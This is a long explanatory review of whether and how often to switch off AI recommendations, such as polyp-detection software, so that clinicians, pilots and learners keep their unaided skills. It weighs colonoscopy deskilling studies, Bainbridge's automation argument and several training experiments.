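# Withholding AI recommendations to train people: how often and under what conditions

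## What does it mean to withhold a recommendation, and why do it?

Withholding a recommendation means deliberately switching off an AI system's advice on some cases so that the person who usually receives it decides alone. For example, a hospital might install computer-aided detection, software that marks suspected polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy (an examination of the large bowel with a camera), and set it to stay off for every fifth patient. The software would work in those examinations too, but the hospital wants the doctor to remain able to find polyps without it.

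People withhold recommendations because they worry about deskilling, a fall in unaided performance after a period of working with an aid. Unaided performance is how well a person does without the recommendation, which can differ from assisted performance, how well the same person does with it in view. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in four Polish endoscopy centres, the adenoma detection rate in unaided examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI software was introduced. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, it cannot rule out other causes.

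The withholding rate is the share of cases in which the AI deliberately shows no recommendation. In the hospital above, it is 20%.

### What a schedule has to settle

A 20% rate doesn't determine which patients the doctor sees without AI. If the software is switched off for every fifth patient, a doctor who keeps count can predict the unaided case and may slow down for it. If patients are chosen at random at the same rate, the doctor can't predict the case by counting. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a paper by eye doctors and airline safety staff, go further and suggest unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI to test whether clinicians can still work safely without it.

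Unaided cases can come at unpredictable times, but a doctor who uses detection software needs to know when the case begins that the software is off. Such software shows nothing for most of an examination, and a clean screen normally means that it has found nothing suspicious. A doctor who does not know that it is off will therefore take the clean screen for an all-clear.

A schedule can withhold recommendations on single cases or on whole blocks of cases. In the Polish trial behind the figures above, the software was switched on or off by examination date rather than by patient, according to the American College of Gastroenterology (2025). A schedule can also stay fixed or adapt to the person and the moment. Ong and colleagues note that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the workload is low or the weather is good. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes tracking the progress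 of junior staff and giving them tasks at the edge of their current ability. Fading, an old idea in teaching, is another adaptive schedule, in which learners get help on most cases at first and on fewer as they improve.

The unaided cases can be live work or stored cases, such as a recorded colonoscopy or a run on a simulator. A stored case puts no patient at risk, and the answer is already known, so the person can find out at once whether they were right. However, practicing on stored cases takes time away from live work. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends AI-free periods in case conferences, examinations and planning exercises. Trainees form their own assessment, then see the AI's, and have to say what it added and where it might be wrong. This is a commit-first arrangement, in which the person records a decision before the recommendation appears. The withholding rate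 is zero because the recommendation still appears, even though the trainee has done the thinking alone.

### Three aims

People withhold AI recommendations to teach a new skill, to maintain an existing one, or to keep someone alert enough to catch the AI's errors. A schedule that serves one of these aims may do little for another.

A trainee who has always had the software has no earlier skill to lose, but may never develop one. Ong and colleagues call this "never skilling" and suggest that hospitals might restrict access to AI until trainees have basic clinical competence. The withholding rate would then start at 100% and later drop. Fading starts with much help and gradually reduces it, so the withholding rate rises. People who agree about the aim can therefore disagree about which way the rate should move. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), an economic model of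 how firms divide work between people and AI, mentions two ways to restrict early use: staged access, and a minimum number of cases that a worker must handle before getting the AI.

An experienced doctor who relies on AI risks losing skills through disuse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, uses "de-skilling" only for the atrophy of a skill the learner once had, and says that reinstating the practice AI displaced is, in principle, a straightforward remedy. An expert presumably needs fewer unaided cases than a beginner, but needs them for as long as the aid stays in use, because the skill can always decline from neglect. Omer Ahmad of University College London recommended regular practice sessions without AI for this reason, according to The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*.

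Alertness is a separate matter from skill, because even people whose skills are intact can overrely on AI, meaning that they accept a wrong recommendation, often when they would have decided correctly alone. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU privacy authority, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. Practice without AI might help such readers form firmer opinions to weigh against the AI's. But it doesn't give them practice at rejecting wrong suggestions, so any benefit would have to carry over from deciding alone to checking the AI, and only experiments can show whether it does.

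### Why results during practice mislead

The hospital can't tell whether its schedule is working from the doctor's results with the software on, or from those with it off. Psychologists of learning have known the reason for decades.

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reserve the word "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support long-term retention and the transfer of a skill to new situations. "Performance" is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it. Either can change without the other. They describe a 1929 study in which Krueger had two groups study lists of words until they could recall every word. One group stopped there, and the other continued until it had done twice as many trials. The extra trials couldn't raise scores that were already perfect, but the group that did them remembered more on tests up to 28 days later.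 In 1969, Stelmach trained people to climb a ladder and gave one group much more rest than the other. The rested group climbed more rungs during training, but the tired group had caught up by a later test, because fatigue had lowered its training scores while it went on learning.

With an AI aid, practice scores tend to overstate what people have learned, because the recommendation raises the score while it is visible. Singh and colleagues cite a school experiment by Bastani and others in which students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems than their classmates. After the tutor was removed, they scored lower than students who had never used it.

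A retention test, taken later and without the aid, is therefore needed to show what a person has kept or learned. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* gives a further reason for such a test. A good result in an assisted case may come from sound reasoning, effective help, or errors that happened to cancel out, and the result alone does not show which. The paper's framework therefore tests clinicians later on comparable cases without AI. It also uses these periodic "AI-off anchors" to guide how much support to give next.

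The unaided cases in an ordinary schedule can provide some measure of how well people perform without AI. Ong and colleagues suggest quotas of no-AI cases whose results would serve as a baseline for spotting decline. How the schedule picks those cases then matters a good deal. For example, pilots who fly by hand only in good weather get real practice, but their scores overstate how ready they are for a storm.

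### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument for making people practise without their machines predates the software discussed here. It comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, who was writing about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where automation controls a process and a human operator watches it. Bainbridge starts by observing that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator has to monitor the system and take over when it goes wrong.

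Taking over from automation requires skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly in a few moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often. The watching operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called on in an emergency doesn't have that time.

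Operators are called on to take over when something is wrong. The situation is unusual and needs unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled than average but is likely to be less skilled. Monitoring doesn't keep operators alert either. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Better automation makes interventions rarer and these problems worse, so Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. The first people to monitor an automated plant had also run it by hand, and the system relied on skills that their successors would never acquire.

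Bainbridge's remedy was to let the operator take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, though she did not say how long. She expected some resistance: "If this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." A primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, but training fast and accurate reactions requires a high-fidelity one. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies.

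Bainbridge reasoned from what psychologists knew about skill and attention, and did not test the remedy. Her argument also concerns machines that act, whereas a doctor using detection software still steers the camera and makes every decision. An aid that only advises might displace less practice, but Bainbridge saw a problem there too. She wrote that an operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the sequence of actions, and "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'". How much practice a recommendation displaces probably depends on whether people think before they look at it.

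### Missing advice and false advice

In the same paper, Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators attentive when little happens, because they would then stop trusting the system. An operator who distrusts an aid may duplicate its work. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

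This objection applies to planting errors, not to withholding recommendations. A planted error looks exactly like real advice, so anyone who knows that the hospital plants errors has to wonder about every recommendation, including the genuine ones. When the software is off and the doctor knows it, the doctor has received no false information and has no reason to trust the marks less when they appear for the next patient.

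Planted errors are useful for detecting overreliance on AI advice, which withholding a recommendation cannot do. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations make it standard practice to run drills that test whether a person can recognise mistakes in AI advice. An unaided case tests whether the person can do the job alone, and a doctor could pass either test and fail the other.

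*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether withholding some advice affects people's trust in later advice. The study analysed 455 people who each made eight personal-finance decisions, committing to an answer before an AI responded. For one group the AI always advised. For the other it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions, which the researchers picked at random. All the advice was sound, so any later difference between the groups came from the withholding and not from bad advice. On the last two decisions everyone received a recommendation. Among participants who rated their own financial skill highly, 53.3% of those with the selective AI switched to its suggestion, against 38.2% of those whose AI had always advised. Among the rest, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference too small to distinguish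 from chance.

So gaps in the advice did not generally make people less willing to use it, at least over a quarter of an hour. But the instructions had told participants that the AI gave advice when it would help, which gave them a favorable explanation for the gaps. Abstention in that sense is for cases where the system is unsure or has little to add. A practice schedule also withholds good advice, and a doctor who knows this may react differently to the gaps.

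### Whether the skill is worth keeping

Withholding recommendations to build unaided skill makes sense only if that skill has some value. If the AI is better than the person and always available, each withheld recommendation makes the current decision worse and builds a skill that nobody will ever need. This scenario is already plausible in medicine. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published in BMJ Digital Health & AI, cites studies in which AI systems alone outperformed people with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, but acknowledges that such tasks do not cover the breadth of clinical practice.

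Singh and colleagues formalize this objection in a model where a firm chooses how much to involve a worker who performs worse than the AI. Involving the worker lowers current output but builds skill. If the worker cannot leave for another employer, that skill is valuable only as a fallback for when the AI fails, so the firm should involve the worker less as the AI becomes more reliable. In the model's last period, when there is no future to prepare for, the firm should not involve the worker at all. If workers can change employers, the firm may have to offer practice to attract them, because people prefer jobs that build their skills.

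Not every skill is worth preserving, either. The printing press put scribes out of work, as *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM notes, and few people would want publishers to keep training them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) accepts that always delegating the same task will erode one narrow skill, but argues that a system that frees up a great deal of human judgment should in many respects take priority.

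The objection holds only if both of its conditions are met, and "always available" is the harder one to meet. Bainbridge's operator matters because machines stop or meet conditions their designers never imagined. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds a reason to keep skills even if the AI were always available, which is that people need them to judge the work they hand over. It argues for accepting minor inefficiencies to avoid a future in which people can delegate work but cannot accurately judge the results. How much weight these replies carry depends on the job and on how much worse patients fare in the unaided cases. A hospital with a spare machine has less reason to switch off its polyp software for every fifth patient than one whose doctors spend Fridays at a clinic without the software.

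## Does unaided skill fall when the recommendation is always there?

A hospital that switches off its polyp software to preserve doctors' skills gives up good advice on those patients, and it gains nothing if doctors who always have the advice keep their skills anyway. The best-known evidence that they lose skill comes from a study of the Polish centres where unaided detection fell after AI was introduced. That study deserves a close look, partly because its doctors still did a great deal of work without AI.

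### The Polish study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined the work of 19 doctors at four centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged nearly 28 years. In roughly the three months before the centres installed AI software in late 2021, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In roughly the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the software (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true fall could be small.

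Other things also changed that winter, however. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Doctors with that many more patients may hurry, and would then probably find fewer adenomas. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no data on withdrawal time, which is the time spent inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out.

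Patients examined after the software arrived were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues obtained an odds ratio of 0.69, meaning that the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were 31% lower in the later period. They could not adjust for differences that weren't recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same winter without getting the software, so it can't show whether detection fell for everyone.

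Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations with the software on, compared with 28.4% of those they had done without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is also puzzling, because the same device had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial elsewhere. Detection seems to have been lower that winter whether or not the software was on. The cause could be a heavier workload, different patients, or a real loss of skill that the software only partly made up for, and these figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

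The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, lost 12.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where a group that has had an unusually good few months tends to look worse in the next few, whatever happens in between. Advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to turn into cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. So there is no sign that doctors began to miss them, although they were rare enough that a modest change could easily have gone undetected.

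### Nearly half the examinations were already unaided

After the software arrived, the doctors did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. The centres switched it on and off by date, so they were in effect withholding it for whole days at a time, at more than twice the rate of a hospital that switches it off for every fifth patient. If the fall in detection was real, it happened despite this unaided practice.

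The doctors did 795 unaided colonoscopies in the first period and 648 in the second. The second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, which the researchers set aside so that doctors could get used to the software. Some of those were probably unaided too, so the doctors' unaided practice fell by 18% at most and may not have fallen at all. People with decades of experience do not forget how to find polyps after one winter of slightly less practice, so a lack of practice can hardly have lowered the detection rate.

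Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that doctors who get used to the software become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less over the screen when the software was on, presumably because they were waiting for it to mark something. If doctors keep this habit on days when the software is off, they will be practicing a poor way of searching on those days.

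The study has nevertheless prompted calls for more unaided work. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, recommend "deliberate AI-off practice" in routine work or simulation. They prefer to call the change "skill reallocation", because doctors who can rely on the software to spot polyps may turn their attention to exposing every fold of the bowel or judging what they find. That does harm only if the hospital doesn't preserve the abilities it needs when the software fails or gives misleading results. Their recommendation may be sensible, but the Polish figures give it little support, since these doctors already worked with the AI off almost half the time. The figures don't refute it either, because no centre kept the software on for every patient, so nobody knows whether detection would have fallen further without the unaided days.

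In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers describe the work as "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### The Norwegian trial

One such trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori, one of the trial's leaders, had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor went through three phases: first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven, called trainees here, had done between 100 and 1,000.

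The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. They did not use the adenoma detection rate, which requires a laboratory to examine the tissue.

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trainees | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

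The experienced doctors' detection rate hardly changed. The trainees found more polyps with the software, and the gain remained after adjustment for differences between patients and between doctors (odds ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84). After they stopped using the software, their unadjusted detection rate was still 4.4 percentage points higher than at the start, so they seem to have learned something from using it.

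But the lasting gain disappears in the statistical model, where the odds ratio between the first and third phases is 1.03, or practically no change. The group's average seems to have risen mainly because three of the seven trainees, who had all started with below-average detection rates, did far fewer colonoscopies in the third phase. They did only 14, 17 and 25, after roughly 90 to 110 each in the first. If every trainee had done the same share of the colonoscopies in the third phase as in the first, the rates they achieved would have averaged about 30%, slightly less than at the start. The model adjusts for differences between doctors, which removes most of this distortion.

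The three trainees together found a polyp in 74 of 299 colonoscopies before the software (25%) and in 10 of 56 in the third phase, after it (18%). The drop might be deskilling, but 56 examinations are far too few to tell. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about weaker trainees, who are arguably the people a hospital should worry about most.

A small loss among the other trainees could also have gone unnoticed. Their patients in the third phase were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Doctors find more polyps in older patients and fewer in patients with that disease, so both changes should have raised the detection rate. The figure of 1.03 doesn't appear to be adjusted for these changes, because the researchers included in their fuller model only factors that had shown some effect on their own, and the change from first to third phase had not.

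A further complication is that an average of 17 months passed between a trainee's colonoscopies in the first phase and those in the third. Trainees might be expected to improve over that time, and, as Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge, this improvement could have offset any skill lost through using the software. They also cite a study in which trainees stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, which would leave less improvement to mask a loss. The trial had no group of trainees who never had the software, so it could not separate the two effects.

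The result for experienced doctors is firmer. Their odds ratio between the first and third phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval excludes the Polish figure of 0.69, so a loss that large is unlikely among these six doctors, at least for polyps of the size the trial counted.

### What could reconcile the two studies

Lack of practice alone doesn't explain the loss of skill, because it should have affected the Norwegian doctors more than the Polish ones. The Norwegian doctors used the software in every colonoscopy of the second phase and then did as well without it as before. The Polish doctors went without it almost half the time, but their unaided performance got worse.

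Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The researchers in Poland measured unaided work while the doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas those in Norway measured it after the software was gone for good. The fall in Poland might therefore be a temporary effect of switching back and forth, which fades once doctors know they will get no more help. That would be a problem for withholding schedules, because they make people switch back and forth indefinitely.

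A Japanese study counts against that explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed a hospital in Yokohama that installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. Doctors there alternated between aided and unaided work for three years, much as in Poland. The researchers compared 4,712 matched patients, who were examined by 53 doctors according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without the software did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before the software was installed kept improving in unaided work, and the others stayed level.

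That study has its own weaknesses. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single hospital and that developers of the software were on the research team. (The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish fall occurred especially among less experienced doctors. Every doctor in the Polish study was highly experienced.) Doctors could also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could mask a loss of skill. A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors in Yokohama found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without the software. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancer is hard to overlook, so such a large difference could also mean that sicker patients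 ended up in the rooms without AI.

The choice of measure may also matter. The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegians counted only those of at least 5 millimetres. Since detection of advanced adenomas did not fall in Poland, the additional adenomas missed there may have been mostly small ones, which the Norwegian trial would not have counted.

It's also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never depended on the software, so losing it didn't make them worse. The software didn't raise their detection rate while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it.

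The simplest explanation is that the Polish fall came largely from that winter's workload and patients. This seems at least as likely as deskilling, because so much changed at once and neither of the other two studies found a decline. But neither of those two was a randomised comparison with a group that never used AI, so they can't rule out a modest loss. All three studies cover months or a few years of use by people who had already learned to work alone, so they don't show what constant help does over a whole career.

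### When help replaces the learning

Randomised experiments can settle whether the help itself causes the later drop in skill, which the hospital studies can't. Those published in 2026 are short, and none involved patients.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12. It already had the solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 57%, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11% for the other group.

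Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people who had worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the assistant, which left fewer weak performers in the group that had worked alone. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone on easy problems before the assistant appeared. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% for people who had the assistant against 77% for those who worked alone), and the gap in skipping was small enough to be chance. The gaps were larger again in a third experiment, which used reading-comprehension questions. People who had the assistant answered 76% of questions correctly and skipped 8%, while those who worked alone answered 89%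 correctly and skipped 1%.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of assistant users who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked alone. People chose how to use the assistant, so the less motivated may have been more likely to ask for answers. But the groups had scored about the same before the assistant appeared.

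People don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour, so these experiments provide little evidence about gradual loss of skill. They point to two other problems. People who copied answers missed the practice that the others were getting, and they also seem to have become less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder than it did before.

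That second effect resembles what Budzyń and colleagues suspect of the Polish doctors, and it would directly affect a withholding schedule, because an unaided case often follows a run of aided ones. But the participants got the same pay whether they solved a problem or skipped it, and a doctor treating a patient has stronger reasons to persist. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after the assistant was removed, and they say nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

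Programming is a closer parallel to learning a job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete coding tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest. Shen and Tamkin did not find that the assistant saved significant time on average.

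Quiz scores here also varied widely with how engineers used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. The engineers again chose how to use the assistant, and the groups were small, so the comparison is suggestive at best. It is consistent with the result for hints in the fraction experiment. An aid that leaves the person to do the thinking may do little harm even if it is always available, in which case there would be less reason to withhold it.

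The evidence that constant help impairs learning is therefore better than the evidence that it erodes an established skill. The school experiment with an AI tutor mentioned earlier also suggests that constant help impairs learning. Liu and colleagues add that the harm was smaller with a version of that tutor designed to support learning instead of simply giving answers. All these experiments compare AI help on every task with no AI help, so they don't directly test what withholding it on some tasks would achieve.

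### Which skills are most exposed

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than doctors, and studies of them show that some skills last better than others without practice. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised these skills. They made more mistakes in the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

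In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator and measured how far each strayed from the correct path. Pilots with less recent practice flew less precisely. This doesn't necessarily contradict Casner and colleagues, because a skill can decline measurably and still be good enough to land the aircraft. But the study compared different pilots at one point in time. Pilots who fly by hand less often also tend to fly different routes and aircraft, so their lack of practice may not account for the whole difference.

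Bainbridge expected both physical and mental skills to suffer. The evidence from pilots supports her more clearly on mental skills. The programmers' results also support her there, since they did worst on quiz questions that asked them to find errors in code. Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did their research, points out that people who use AI to write code still need this skill to catch its mistakes.

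People can also forget routine procedures, given enough time. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. They had gone without practice for far longer than any of the colonoscopy studies covered, and their case is probably closer to what people fear from AI.

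When doctors use polyp-detection software, steering the camera is probably the skill least at risk, because they still do it in every examination. Searching the bowel wall is more at risk, because the software can do part of it. Interpreting ambiguous growths would be at risk if the software also gave a diagnosis. People are most likely to lose the skills that the aid takes over, so a withholding schedule has to make them practice those skills unaided.

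Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more often while the automation was flying struggled most with the mental tasks. People whose minds wander may be worse at such tasks anyway. But if the wandering itself weakens the skill, a pilot's skill depends on what they do while the automation is on as well as how often it is off.

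## What happened when experiments switched an aid off at intervals?

Few experiments have tested schedules that fall between constant help and no help. Most of these were aviation studies, some more than thirty years old, and none used a modern AI system. Only one experiment followed people for weeks to see whether they could still do the job by hand. The others looked mainly at how well people monitor automation and how they cope with frequent switching.

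### Nine weeks of flight planning

The experiment closest to a withholding schedule is in a master's thesis from Iowa State University, *Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018). Volz taught 59 students who had never planned a flight to use an E6-B, a circular slide rule that pilots use to calculate headings, speeds, distances and fuel. Students who made mistakes on a practice test got individual help until they could answer every question correctly.

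The students then attended five sessions, two weeks apart. They answered the same six questions each time, with different numbers. One asked how much fuel an aircraft needs for 3 hours and 20 minutes if it burns 7.5 gallons an hour. The manual group used the slide rule in every session. The automation group used it in the first and last sessions, and used a tablet program that did the calculation in the middle three. The alternating group used the slide rule in the first, third and fifth sessions and the tablet program in the second and fourth. In the three middle sessions, the withholding rate was 100% for the manual group, 33% for the alternating group and 0% for the automation group.

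Only 46 students completed all five sessions. The table shows the average share of questions that each group answered correctly.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual group | 73% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Alternating group | 75% | 90% (tablet) | 45% | 95% (tablet) | 47% |
| Automation group | 78% | 95% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 97% (tablet) | 37% |

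The alternating group's final score was between those of the other two groups and closer to the manual group's, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Volz also compared how much each group's score had fallen since the first session. The automation group's score had fallen significantly more than the manual group's, though only just (p = 0.045), while the alternating group's decline was not clearly different from either. The thesis gives the automation group's first-session score as 78% in its tables but 95% in one passage, so the final scores are more reliable than the measured declines.

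Alternating had a clearer effect on how hard the last session felt. On a scale from 0 to 20, students rated their workload at an average of 5.7 in the automation group, 3.9 in the alternating group and 2.6 in the manual group. The automation group's rating was significantly higher than both others. That group also took longest, at 10 minutes, against 8.9 for the alternating group and 6.8 for the manual group, but only the gap between the automation and manual groups was statistically significant. Extra effort could matter in its own right if it makes people give up sooner, as people in the fraction experiments did after losing their assistant.

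### More practice or more recent practice?

Much of the loss was unrelated to the tablet. The manual group never used it, yet its score fell by 20 points in the first two weeks and then stayed roughly level. One successful practice test was evidently not enough to make the skill last. Volz suggests that a lack of feedback contributed, because the students never learned which of their answers were wrong. A student who starts to misread the slide rule can repeat the mistake every two weeks without the practice correcting it.

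If the alternating group did keep more skill than the automation group, there are two possible reasons. Its members had used the slide rule in two sessions before the final test, while the automation group had used it in one. They had also used it more recently, four weeks before the test instead of eight. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and they would lead to different schedules. A hospital could put all its unaided colonoscopies into one month and leave the software on for the rest of the year if the total amount of practice matters, but it would have to spread them out if recent practice matters.

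A fourth group could have helped test whether recency mattered. It would have used the slide rule in the first two sessions, the tablet in the next two, and the slide rule again in the last. These students would have had as much manual practice as the alternating group, but their most recent practice would have been six weeks old instead of four. If their final score had been lower than the alternating group's, that would have pointed to recency.

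The scores weakly suggest that recency matters. All the students had completed exactly one manual session before they used the slide rule for the second time, but the gap since that session varied. The manual group scored 53% after two weeks, the alternating group 45% after four and the automation group 37% after eight. The amount of earlier practice can't explain this pattern. The score fell by eight percentage points each time the gap doubled, but the groups were too small to establish such a neat relationship.

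Even this comparison doesn't show whether using the tablet itself did any harm. The students with longer gaps between manual sessions had also used the tablet in more sessions, and no group took a break from the task between manual sessions instead. Volz concludes that working with an aid does not provide the practice needed to keep a manual skill. The results fit that conclusion, but they would be the same if the students had just forgotten what they hadn't practised, in which case the aid is harmful only because it takes the place of practice.

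The alternating group's last two manual scores were 45% and 47%, which suggests that an unaided session every four weeks stopped the decline without reversing it. The manual group practised twice as often and held steady at just over 50%, a small improvement for twice the practice, if the difference is real at all. Working unaided was also slower and less accurate. In the third session, the alternating group got 45% of the questions right and took 12 minutes, while the automation group got 97% right in about 5.

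Dropout further weakens the comparison. Eighteen students from the manual group and 16 from the automation group finished, but only 12 from the alternating group did. If the groups started at about the same size, the alternating group lost about eight of its 20 members. Those who left may have been those who found switching between slide rule and tablet hardest, which would make the alternating schedule look better than it was.

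Volz also interviewed six pilots, who preferred to let software do exact calculations and to keep a rough estimate in their heads as a check. They thought beginners should first learn to calculate by hand, to develop a sense of when a figure looks wrong. The experiment didn't test this idea, because the students received step-by-step instructions for the tablet so that it would give correct answers, and they never had to spot a wrong one. Their scores therefore measure how well they could work alone, but not how well they could supervise the aid.

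### Handing back a task that people were only watching

Researchers at the Catholic University of America studied supervision in the 1990s, in experiments that came close to Bainbridge's idea of a hands-on period in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, gave people three jobs to do at once in a simulated cockpit. They had to keep a moving target centred, manage the fuel in several tanks, and watch an engine display that software was already monitoring. The software missed some engine faults, which people had to catch. A doctor whose detection software marks most but not all polyps is in a similar position.

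The experiment lasted three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, the researchers switched off one group's engine software for 10 minutes, so its members had to find every fault themselves. The withholding rate was 11%, or 10 minutes out of 90. In a second group, only members who had been missing too many faults did the same 10 minutes of manual work. Everyone else had the software throughout.

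*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of research for the US Navy, includes an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment and gives the detection rates. The 18 participants were not pilots. During the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught only about 35% of the faults that the software missed. After the manual block, the two groups that had taken over the task caught about 62%, significantly more than the group that had the software throughout. In a previous experiment at the same laboratory, people who monitored the engines entirely by hand caught more than 75%. If that figure applies here too, 10 minutes of manual work reversed about two-thirds of the drop in detection associated with using the software.

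The gain faded over the remaining 40 minutes. According to the overview in Morrison's volume, a manual block restored detection to about its level at the start of the experiment, but it then declined at much the same rate as before. The original decline had taken only about 20 minutes to appear. So the manual block seems to have reset people's attention without making it last longer.

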